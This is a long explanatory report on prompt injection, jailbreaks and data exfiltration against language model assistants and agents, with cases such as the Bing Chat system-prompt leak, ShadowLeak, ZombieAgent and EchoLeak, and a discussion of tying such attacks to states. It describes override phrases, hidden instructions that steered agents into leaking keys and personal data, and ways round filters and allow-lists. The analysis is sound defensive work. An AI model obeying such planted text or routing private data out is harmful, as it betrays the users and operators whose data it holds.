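# Prompt injection and data extraction through exposed language model interfaces, and the part played by state-sponsored actors

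## Language model interfaces, exposure and degrees of state involvement

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies offer these models through interfaces such as chat websites, connections for other software, and assistants inside email and office programs. Anyone whose text reaches a model through an interface can try to turn it against the people who run it or rely on it. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. In data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reveal private or proprietary information, such as an employee's email, a passage from its training text, or enough answers to build a copy of the model. Criminals, rival companies and security researchers all have reasons to try these attacks. It is harder to establish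 how often hacking groups that work for governments try them, partly because published reports use words like "nexus" and "associated with" for ties of very different strength.

### One request, followed through

An engineering firm might give its staff an assistant that can search their email and the web. An employee could then ask it what the supplier in Gdańsk quoted for valves and whether that is a fair price.

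The employee's question is a small part of what the model receives. The program that runs the assistant first adds the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is normally hidden from the employee. Here the instructions might be to keep salary data out of replies and to use two tools, a mailbox search and a web search. Any earlier conversation comes next, and then the question. All of this text is the context, and the model has nothing else to work from except what it learned in training.

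The program sends the context to the company hosting the model over an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software make requests of another. The company's software splits the text into tokens, chunks of a few characters that are often a short word or part of a longer one. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats. Developers bill and measure traffic by the token, so reports of large-scale copying tend to give figures in billions of tokens.

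In this case the model first produces a tool call, a short structured request that names the mailbox search and the words to look for. The model cannot open a mailbox, so the program runs the search with the employee's access rights and pastes the three messages it finds into the context. The model runs again on the longer text and produces a call for a web search, and the program pastes in some price lists. On the third run the model writes its answer.

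A model connected to tools in this way is an agent. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium that looks after shared standards, a model without tools can only tell its user to send an email or update a customer record, and it has to guess at whatever it cannot see. Most such connections use a standard called the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it as open-source software in November 2024 and gave it to the foundation about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) count nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. This figure doesn't measure the number of working agents, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, but it does show that connecting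 models to tools has become common.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the firm's program the host. The host creates a separate client for each outside connection, and each client connects to exactly one server, which offers a tool or a store of data. The mailbox would be one server and the web search another. The host also enforces security rules, handles the user's consent, and combines what the servers return.

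The designers deliberately kept the servers separate. Each server receives only the information it needs and cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers, so the web search provider does not get the employee's mail. This protects each server's data from the others, but it protects the model much less, because the host gathers the results from every server into a single context. By the third run, that context contains the firm's own instructions, a supplier's email and a stranger's web page.

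### Three kinds of exposure

Some interfaces, such as public chatbots and commercial APIs, are designed to accept text from strangers, so attackers can reach them the same way customers do. Operators can require an account and a payment card and can limit use, but attackers have ways around these controls. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes scripts that register premium accounts and get past phone verification, and relay programs that pool many accounts behind one address. Attackers with tools like these lose little when an account is banned.

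Others are open by mistake, usually because somebody has put a model on their own server and left it reachable from the internet without a password. Zenity Labs, a security research team, compared four popular programs and found that the defaults differ a good deal:

- Ollama, which runs models on the owner's hardware, has no built-in authentication. It accepts only local connections at first, but owners often change one setting and open it to every network.
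- LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to many commercial models, listens on all networks from the start. The owner has to set up authentication, and some rely on weak or default keys.
- LangServe publishes certain endpoints without authentication, though someone has to choose to make it reachable from outside.
- OpenClaw, an agent with wide access to its owner's computer, requires authentication and accepts only local connections by default. Owners misconfigure or override these settings anyway.

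The damage from an open port depends on which program is exposed. A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can use its model and computing power for free. An open LiteLLM gateway can give them access to commercial models that someone else pays for, and an open OpenClaw instance may give them control of the machine. These programs use predictable ports and list their models on request, and automated scanners search for them continuously.

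The engineering firm's assistant has neither problem, but because it reads email, it is exposed through content even if it sits behind the company login with every port closed. Anyone who knows an employee's address can place text in its context, and so can anyone whose page turns up in a web search. The sender needs no account, never touches the interface, and need not be active when the text arrives. A password fixes exposure by mistake, but exposure through content has no equivalent fix, since the firm is paying for the assistant to read what outsiders write.

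### What an outsider can take

Four things are worth taking through an interface, and they belong to different people.

1. Data in the context and in connected accounts. For the engineering firm this means the valve quotation, but also anything else the employee's access rights cover, because the program will run a mailbox search for salaries as readily as one for valves. The loss falls on the user and the firm.
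2. Memorised training data. A model retains some passages from its training text closely enough to reproduce them. If these include a private person's address or a copyrighted book, the injured party may never have used the model at all.
3. The system prompt. Operators write their business rules into it, and sometimes, unwisely, passwords. It also lists the tools, which makes it useful to someone who is planning a further attack.
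4. The model's abilities. An outsider who collects enough answers can train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Developers use it legitimately on their own models. It becomes an attack when the owner has not given permission.

An attacker who wants an employee's mail has to get text into that employee's assistant or take control of the assistant. Someone who wants memorised text or the model's abilities can get them by querying a public API repeatedly, without access to any victim's deployment. None of this requires stealing the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Stealing that file means breaking into the developer's computers, a conventional intrusion that raises different questions of defence.

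### Tying an attack to a government

Investigators start from traces such as a piece of malware, a rented server or a habit of working, and group those with direct links into a cluster. Mandiant, a security firm now owned by Google, labels each cluster UNC, for "uncategorized", plus a number. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) describes how clusters grow and merge, and how a few "graduate" to a named group. A cluster graduates only once analysts understand how the group operates at each phase of an attack and have tied it to a state-aligned programme or a criminal operation. Mandiant labels state-sponsored groups APT, for advanced persistent threat, and financially motivated ones FIN. In March 2019 the firm had 50 APT and FIN groups and thousands of clusters that had not graduated.

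Berninger's team built a model to help sort intrusions into groups. For each group, the model weights an item by multiplying its share of the group's records of that type by the natural logarithm of the inverse of its frequency across all groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that malware families A and B each make up half of a cluster's malware records, and that 2 of 50 known groups use A while 45 use B. Then A weighs 0.5 × ln(50/2), about 1.6, and B weighs 0.5 × ln(50/45), about 0.05. Rare tools therefore count much more than common ones. The model compares two groups by the angle between their lists of weights, topic by topic, and combines the results. To learn how much each topic should count, the team split well-known groups into artificial clusters and checked which topics best matched the pieces back together. A high score means that two sets of intrusions look alike, but it does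 not identify the government behind either of them.

According to *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, advanced states can now find the machines behind an intrusion without much trouble, but finding the people, organisations or states that are legally responsible remains hard. Attackers disguise themselves, and the few international rules on attribution are vague.

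Jason Healey, a policy analyst at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, criticised governments for "attribution fixation" in *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012). He used the term for the belief that nobody can judge which nation was behind an attack until forensics has identified the attacking machines. He argued that "who is to blame?" can matter more to policymakers than "who did it?", and that nations should answer for major attacks that come from their territory or their citizens. He also proposed a spectrum of state responsibility, covering governments that ignore, encourage, support or conduct an attack.

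Four grades of state involvement are enough to classify the evidence on language models. A government directs an attack when its own officers carry it out or give the orders. It sponsors an attack when it employs or funds the attackers, even if they choose the targets. The third grade covers attacks that a government tolerates or merely knows about. Finally, an attack is unattributed when nobody has published grounds for tying it to a government. Zenity Labs recorded some probes of unsecured model servers written in Russian or Chinese. Such probes are unattributed, because the language of a probe does not show whether the sender works for a government.

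Each degree of state involvement needs different evidence. An investigator needs something close to an order to show that a state directed an attack, and something close to a payroll record to show that it sponsored one. A claim that the state was aware of an attack can rest on much less, and outsiders can seldom check it. Official statements often make the degree of involvement less clear. In December 2014 the FBI announced that the North Korean government was "responsible" for the attack on Sony Pictures, but said it could not share all its information because it had to protect its sources. TaoSecurity's *What Does "Responsibility" Mean for Attribution?* (2014), a blog post, compared the US government's statements with Healey's spectrum and found that they fitted a range of positions on it.

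A more recent accusation is worded more carefully. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, accuses six companies of copying American models' abilities "likely with Chinese government awareness". "Likely" limits the agencies' confidence, and "awareness" means only that officials knew about the campaigns, not that they ordered or paid for them. Healey's approach might still hold Beijing to account, but that would not make the companies state-sponsored hacking groups, and a tally that included them would no longer be a count of such groups.

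Confidence about who did something is also separate from how closely they are tied to a state. Analysts can be certain that a group did something and still be unsure who pays it. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* explains the company's labels for the link between an incident and a named group: "Mandiant Confirmed" for full confidence, "Mandiant Suspected" for moderate or high confidence, and "Possible Association" for low confidence. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, scores each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility when it assigns activity to a cluster, a temporary group or a named actor. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't ensure that different firms agree. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods and groups, warns that organisations' definitions of a group may overlap only in part and that they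 may disagree about specific activity.

Since July 2026, Google has been replacing APT numbers with two-word names whose second word gives the group's origin or type: CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea, RELIC for Russia and COMET for criminals (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, 2026). APT31, for example, is now TIDE CASTLE. Google keeps UNC for clusters in the early stages of investigation. The UNC label alone does not indicate whether a state is involved. Google's May report links UNC6201 to China, while UNC6780 is a criminal gang.

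### The model as tool and the model as target

The same May report has separate parts on "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target", and the distinction matters for any claim about states. When a hacker uses a model to write a phishing email or look for flaws in a router, the model is a tool and the victim is whoever receives the email or owns the router. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, is a clear example. It sends a description of what is on the victim's screen to Google's Gemini model, gets back an action and a position, and taps or swipes there. The phone's owner is the victim, and Gemini is a tool that another capable model could in principle replace.

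An attacker who targets a model wants what a particular deployment holds or can reach, or what that model has learned, so no other model can serve as a substitute. Google Threat Intelligence Group included in this category the malicious add-ons that strangers published for OpenClaw. It also included the tampering with LiteLLM's code by the gang behind UNC6780, who were after cloud passwords and keys. Through early 2026, Google's analysts had seen no breakthrough in getting past the core security logic of the leading models. Attackers targeted the software around the models instead, using methods that predate language models.

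Some operations fall into both categories. Thieves who steal access to paid AI services attack one party's account to get a tool for use against others. Google's September report identifies such theft as a trend, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes a case from the November edition in which a suspected North Korean group altered a settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor. The attack targeted the agent's user, but it was not prompt injection because it did not require the model to follow the attackers' instructions.

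A list of state groups that "use prompt injection" can be long or very short, depending on whether it includes groups that use role-play to get around a model's refusals. Google's May report describes a China-linked cluster that told Gemini to act as a security expert so that it would help find flaws in routers. A caption in the report classes such role-play as "a simple form of prompt injection". Under the more usual distinction it is a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The cluster was Gemini's user, it took nothing from anyone else's deployment, and its intended victims were router owners.

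## What prompt injection is and why it works

Google's caption and the usual distinction differ on whose instructions an attack has to override. A prompt injection overrides those of the operator or user. The context contains text from people the operator trusts and from people it doesn't, and the model acts on the untrusted text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C traces the fault to how developers build applications. They join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

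### One string of text

A translation service is about the simplest application that is vulnerable to prompt injection. The developer writes a fixed instruction to translate from English into Spanish, and the program appends the customer's text and sends the whole string to a model. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, did this with an early OpenAI model, which correctly translated a sentence about a dog that protects the living room from invading chickens.

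The day before, Riley Goodside had posted a different result from the same model. He gave GPT-3 a text to translate that told it to ignore the directions above and give a certain joke phrase as the translation, and it printed the phrase. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's part of the prompt, saying that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must not follow them. GPT-3 printed the joke phrase again. The model received the warning as more text in the same string, where it competed with the order that came after it.

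Current chat models receive their context with role markers, special tokens that label each stretch of text as the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own output or the result of a tool. Outsiders normally cannot insert these markers, because the application adds them. Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. But the markers, instructions and data are all tokens in one sequence, and no component of the model prevents text marked as tool output from influencing the answer as a command would. The model follows the ranking only as well as it has learned to in training.

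Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how reliably models use role markers to identify the source of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker around a given token from a model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the trace left by the markers. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the markers determined the role, the classifier should have classified these messages as tool output. Instead, across the four models they examined, it assigned a probability of 76 to 88% to user text and never more than 20% to tool output. Text that reads like a user's request leaves much the same trace inside the model as text the application has marked as a user's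 request.

They also tested whether attacks succeed more often when this confusion is stronger. They hid the same command, to send a file to an outside server, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the framing around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier scored the text as least user-like and 70% when it scored the text as most user-like. The command's content cannot explain this difference because it never changed. The highest-scoring framings simply stated that the text came from the user. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the result may not carry over to larger ones. The classifier may also detect information in a model's activations that the model does not use.

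A model can resist an injection either because it identifies the text as coming from a web page and gives it no authority, or because it was trained on similar attacks. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely mainly on their training on similar attacks. That would explain why a model can score almost perfectly on a fixed set of test attacks and then fail when a person rewords them.

### From a joke phrase to a poisoned web page

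Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, by analogy with an older attack on databases. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any post mentioning remote work. Strangers soon got it to say that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

In February 2023 Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search chatbot, to early testers. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reports that Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print its system prompt a day after the launch by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and write out the start of the document above. The prompt included the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Liu's screenshot was weak evidence on its own, because a language model can invent a plausible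 system prompt. The next day, however, Marvin von Hagen obtained the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer, and Microsoft later confirmed that it was genuine.

In all these cases the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, describes indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never touches the chatbot but plants text where it will read it. Some of the tests used Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, where it could read the page a user had open. Bing Chat followed instructions hidden from human readers in the page's code. In one session it answered a question about the next day's weather, then asked about the user's plans and work, learned that the user was a journalist, and tried to get the journalist's real name. The planted text had told it to persuade the user without raising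 suspicion, but had suggested no topics or techniques. Greshake and colleagues imagined the attackers as nation-states looking for journalists or whistle-blowers, but they had no case of a state doing this.

At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page because its filter checked only what users typed. Other demonstrations were weaker. Several ran on mock applications with prepared content, and the researchers reported examples but no success rates. An injection into a programming assistant worked in small tests but was much less effective in larger programs. Still, the research showed that an outsider could steer a commercial product through content alone, and the engineering firm's assistant is exposed in the same way.

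### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Three questions separate the attacks: who the attacker is, who gets hurt, and whose instructions the model stops following.

| | Who attacks | Who is harmed | Whose instructions the model sets aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Usually the operator | The operator's, in the system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone who wrote content the model reads | Usually the user, often the operator too | The user's, and often the operator's |
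| Jailbreak | The user | Usually a third party, such as the target of a scam | The developer's, learned in training |

Willison (2024) wrote a post complaining that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. His test, as quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. If it hasn't, the attack is not prompt injection. The test works well for a model with no system prompt but less well for commercial chatbots. Nearly all of these put a system prompt before the user's text, so jailbreaking them also involves joined text. The two attacks still differ in whose instructions are overridden.

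Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that both OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. When NIST, the US standards agency, did the same, Willison called it a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, a page of his collected notes. The broader usage makes some sense because both attacks work through crafted input. But it means a company can buy "prompt injection protection" that only stops its own users from asking for forbidden things and leaves its email assistant as exposed as before.

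A single attack can combine prompt injection and jailbreaking. Greshake and colleagues planted a jailbreak in a web page to make Bing Chat give false summaries. The injection took control from the user, and the jailbreak overcame the model's training against producing falsehoods.

### Three hard cases

**The hacker who poses as a security auditor.** In the sample prompt that Google Threat Intelligence Group printed, the user also claims to be auditing a device. The user lies about their purpose but claims no authority over the operator. The lie works against only the rules Google trained into Gemini, so the usual distinction makes it a jailbreak. Ye and colleagues use a middle definition, which counts a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text impersonates a higher-ranking role, such as the system prompt. The auditor prompt doesn't meet that definition either, because an auditor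 is still a user. Von Hagen also lied to Bing Chat about who he was, but his attack was direct prompt injection, because he claimed to be one of the people who built the system and got past the operator's instructions.

Suppose a web page contains no instructions but gives the wrong price for valves, and the firm's assistant repeats it. The employee has been misled, perhaps deliberately, but the assistant did what the employee asked, using false information. Greshake and colleagues noted that search chatbots were already making factual mistakes and citing one another's errors without any adversarial prompting. OWASP's 2026 list, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, keeps misinformation separate from prompt injection. The distinction is harder to draw when a false statement concerns authority. "The following text is from the user" contains no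 command, yet Ye and colleagues found that statements of this sort were the most effective at making a model read the next sentence as the user's. The test is therefore the statement's effect rather than its grammar. A false statement that changes the answer is misinformation, but it becomes an injection if it makes the model drop the employee's task for somebody else's.

Whether asking for the system prompt counts as prompt injection depends on the operator's instructions. If the system prompt doesn't tell the model to keep it private, a user who asks for it and gets it hasn't overridden anything, though the operator may not have wanted it disclosed. OWASP lists that risk separately as hidden context exposure. Liu's request to Bing Chat was prompt injection because he told the model to ignore its instructions, and the text it printed included a codename it had been instructed to withhold.

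### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after an older attack called SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds each query by joining strings, placing a visitor's name between quotation marks in the middle of a command. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the name early, and the database executes the rest of what they typed as a command, such as one that deletes the table of users.

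Parameterised queries stop this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for that placeholder. The database treats whatever the visitor types only as a name to look up, so typing a deletion command gives an empty result.

Willison at first hoped for a way to call a model with the instructions in one field and the data in another. One OpenAI model of the time already accepted the two separately, but injections in the data field still worked. Separate fields don't help if the model processes their contents together. Within four days, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

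David C, who is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the fullest version of the argument. It runs as follows.

1. A database treats instructions and data differently by nature. It carries out an instruction, while data is something it stores or uses in a query.
2. Engineers can enforce a difference that exists. Parameterised queries do so at the root, whatever the input.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It predicts the next token from all the text so far.
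4. Existing defences include detecting injections, training the model to put instructions ahead of data, and marking which text is data. All of them lay a distinction over a technology that does not contain it.
5. These defences can make an injection less likely, but there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix the problem properly, as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The move from the fourth to the fifth is a forecast, and David C words it as one. A model might learn a reliable boundary even though its design does not supply one. Ye and colleagues treat this as an open research problem, but their measurements of current models are not encouraging. A detector that is itself a language model is also vulnerable, since it has to read the attacker's text too. Willison shared an example by Marco Buono in which the text included an instruction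 to report that no injection had taken place, and the detector followed it.

David C would rather treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a highly privileged component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its operators should assume that it will sometimes be fooled and limit the consequences.

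That advice leads to the best reply to his pessimism, which is that the boundary can be outside the model. When the firm's assistant produces a tool call, conventional software controls whether it runs, and the wording of an email can't change a fixed rule in that software. David C himself recommends such safeguards, along with a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. OWASP's project leads, quoted in HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, likewise advise developers to stop trying to build a model nobody can fool and to design the system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it.

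The reply is right about actions but applies less well to answers. A program can refuse to send an email to a stranger, but it has no comparable rule for detecting that a summary omits the supplier's worst terms because the supplier's message contained an instruction to omit them. The rule about privileges also makes the assistant less useful, because it can do little with email if it loses access to the mailbox whenever it reads a message from outside. So the SQL comparison fails for the model and holds only partly for the system around it, depending on how much capability the operator will give up.

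David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. Records do not yet show a wave of prompt injection attacks on that scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list for the third time in August 2026, although relatively few incidents had been recorded. The ranking reflects specialists' fears, and the incident count includes only what someone noticed and reported.

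### Many tries, one success

A defence that stops 99 injections in 100 sounds strong. Whether it is depends on how often the attacker can try. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time, and at least one of 300 about 95% of the time. A defence ten times better cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1% and the figure for 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who sends 1,000 messages is back at 63%. The attacker can cancel out the improvement by sending ten times as many emails, which costs almost nothing. This is why Willison has written that "99% is a failing grade" in application security.

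Real attempts are not independent, however, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Repeating a wording that has failed may be nearly useless. A model with its randomness turned off, as in the tests by Greshake and colleagues, should give the same answer to the same context every time. Wordings also differ a great deal, as the spread from 2% to 70% showed. If half of all wordings never work and the other half work 2% of the time, the average is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once.

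Attackers who learn from their failures succeed much more often than the formula predicts. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a test of 12 published defences by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. Against spotlighting, a method of marking untrusted text as data, it rose from 28% with fixed attacks to 99% with adaptive ones. In a separate competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, human testers beat every defence they faced. Attackers in such a campaign can use what they learned from earlier attempts, so p rises as the attack goes on.

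Defenders also learn from attacks. Two days after Liu published his wording, it no longer worked on Bing Chat, though he soon found another that did. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an injection, so an operator who logs failed tool calls may catch them before they succeed. The operator may shut down an account before it can make 100 obvious attempts.

How much this helps depends on where the attacker practices. Someone who emails the engineering firm's staff doesn't see the assistant's failures and so can't adjust to them. But if the firm uses a commercial product, the attacker can subscribe to it too, set up a mailbox, and practice there for as long as it takes. The firm's logs would then show only the message that had already worked in the attacker's own mailbox.

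## How injected instructions send private data out

An attacker whose message fools the engineering firm's assistant must still get the stolen data to a machine the attacker controls. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together make such a theft possible: the model has access to private data, it reads content that an outsider can write, and it can send information out.

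### Taking away one condition

If the firm's assistant can open web pages as well as search for them, it meets all three conditions, because it also searches a mailbox that holds both salary letters and mail from strangers. A stranger could then send an email with hidden instructions to find the latest salary letter and send its contents to a website, though the theft would fail if any one condition were missing.

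- If the assistant handles each incoming message alone, with no mailbox search and no earlier conversation in its context, it may obey the stranger but has nothing to send except the stranger's own email.
- If it reads only mail and documents that colleagues wrote, the hidden text never enters its context.
- If it can only display plain text to the employee, it may find the letter and write it out, but nobody except the employee sees it.

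Firms find it hardest to keep untrusted content out. Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a Zenity Labs test of a common office setup, in which a customer's support email automatically becomes a ticket in an internal system. The email contained an injection, and when a developer told the programming agent Cursor to look at the ticket, it sometimes sent out an access key. Cursor's makers replied that users should connect it only to sources with trusted content, but the internal ticket system probably looked like such a source.

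Willison thinks the only reliable defence against this kind of theft is to remove one of the three conditions, and the outbound route is usually the easiest to remove. By June 2025 he had listed 17 products in which researchers had found such leaks, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, mostly by blocking the outbound route. But no vendor controls how users combine tools from several vendors, and some tools meet all three conditions on their own. GitHub's MCP server could read public comments that anyone can post, open private code, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

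### Ways out

Most of these thefts use a web address. A browser that requests a page sends the site the full address, even if the page is blank, and sites commonly log it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can therefore get a model to put private text into an address on the attacker's site, then read the text in the site's log.

The model can show the user a link with private data in its address, which sends the data only if the user clicks on it. It can also put the address in an image in its answer, which the browser will fetch without a click. An agent can open the address itself with a tool call.

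An agent that can send emails or post comments can pass data to outsiders without using a web address. In an attack on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes office software, an outsider filed a support ticket containing an injection. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, the tool could add internal data to it, where the outsider could read it. Willison advised having a person confirm any reply that an attacker might see.

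Operators often respond with a list of trusted sites. OpenAI considers such lists insufficient because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at the attacker's server. Lists also go out of date. Salesforce's list for its AgentForce assistant still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customers' contact details in their own logs.

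Whether a firm can detect the theft depends on where the request starts. When the data leaves through an image request, the employee's browser sends that request across the firm's network, and a web gateway or monitoring software on the laptop can record or block it. When an agent hosted by OpenAI opens a page, the request goes straight from OpenAI's data centre to the attacker's server, so only OpenAI can log it. The firm can see only the employee's normal encrypted connection to ChatGPT. It may still have the attacker's email, which came through its mail system, but it has no record of the data leaving and can't tell what the attacker took.

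### ShadowLeak, a repair, and ZombieAgent

Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, is a mode of ChatGPT that reads web pages and documents for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other accounts. *ShadowLeak* describes how researchers at Radware, a network security company, used a single email to make Deep Research leak personal data from a connected mailbox. Their test user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. Deep Research found the employee's name and home address in a genuine personnel message. It then followed instructions hidden in the researchers' email and opened a URL on their server that contained those details.

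Radware calls this a zero-click attack because the victim never opens the malicious email or clicks on anything in it. The victim does have to give the agent a task that makes it read the mailbox.

The researchers needed many attempts. The agent refused a plain order to send personal data out, and refused again when the email presented the order as the user's own request. It also treated the researchers' web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. To find where each attempt failed, the researchers asked the agent what tools it had and read the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. They eventually succeeded by surrounding the order with false claims of authority and having the agent encode the data, supposedly to protect it, so that the software sending the request received only a harmless-looking string.

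Radware reports that the final version worked every time in repeated tests, but does not give the number of tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) prints part of an email that matches Radware's published example and reports that it worked 50% of the time when the user made the same request. Both figures could be right, since Radware wrote several variants and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report. Even at a 50% success rate, ten independent attempts would give an attacker at least one success 99.9% of the time.

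OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, about seven weeks after the report, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. According to Radware's later account, OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from modifying web addresses, so it could open an address only as received, even when told to add something to it. In September 2025, Anthropic announced a similar rule for a tool that lets Claude fetch web pages, which barred Claude from opening addresses it had made up itself. Willison thought this gave good protection against the common attacks, though Anthropic warned that some risk remained.

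On 26 September, 23 days after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved, one of the same researchers reported a way round the rule. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email supplies a ready-made address for each letter and digit, plus one for a space. ChatGPT opens these addresses unaltered, in the order that spells out the stolen text, and the attacker reads the text from the server's log.

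The rule restricted what an address could contain, but the choice among fixed addresses can also carry information. One address for each of 26 letters, 10 digits and a space makes 37, so each visit can convey up to log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. A nine-letter surname takes nine visits, whereas ShadowLeak needed one. The rule didn't prevent the theft, but it made it slower and caused it to leave more traces in OpenAI's records.

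OpenAI's restrictions on memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT keep facts about a user between conversations, had a similar gap. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat once it had read from a connected account, so an email could not plant a lasting instruction in memory. But it could still use its memory first and read the connected account afterwards. Radware put an instruction in a file. When the user shared the file, ChatGPT saved to its memory an order to read the attacker's email whenever the user sent a message, and the leak then continued in every new chat. In another test, the researchers altered a medical history held in memory so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, which closing every outbound channel would not have prevented.

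OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the report. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware did not say how OpenAI fixed it.

OpenAI's address rule targeted the way ShadowLeak used the channel but left the channel open. A defender who takes this approach has to anticipate every form in which information can leave. The alternative is to close the channel altogether, but a research agent needs to open web pages to do its job.

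OpenAI's post of January 2026 describes a rule that falls between the two. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Such an address is much less likely to contain a particular user's private data. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for a different site or shows the user a warning. The post doesn't mention ZombieAgent, so it's unclear whether this rule is the December repair. In March OpenAI described a broader aim, which is to detect when anything the assistant learned in a conversation is about to go to a third party, and then ask the user or block the transfer. This is a better target than the wording of an address, but OpenAI claims only that the address check prevents leaks the user wouldn't notice through the address itself.

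### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailbox, files, shared sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security research team Aim Labs got data out of Copilot by defeating four defences in turn.

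1. Microsoft ran incoming text through a classifier trained to recognise injections. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
3. The browser would load images only from approved domains, nearly all of them Microsoft's own. One of these, a Teams server, would fetch content from any other site on request, so it passed the stolen data on to the attackers.
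4. Copilot normally cites the messages it has used. The email told the recipient never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

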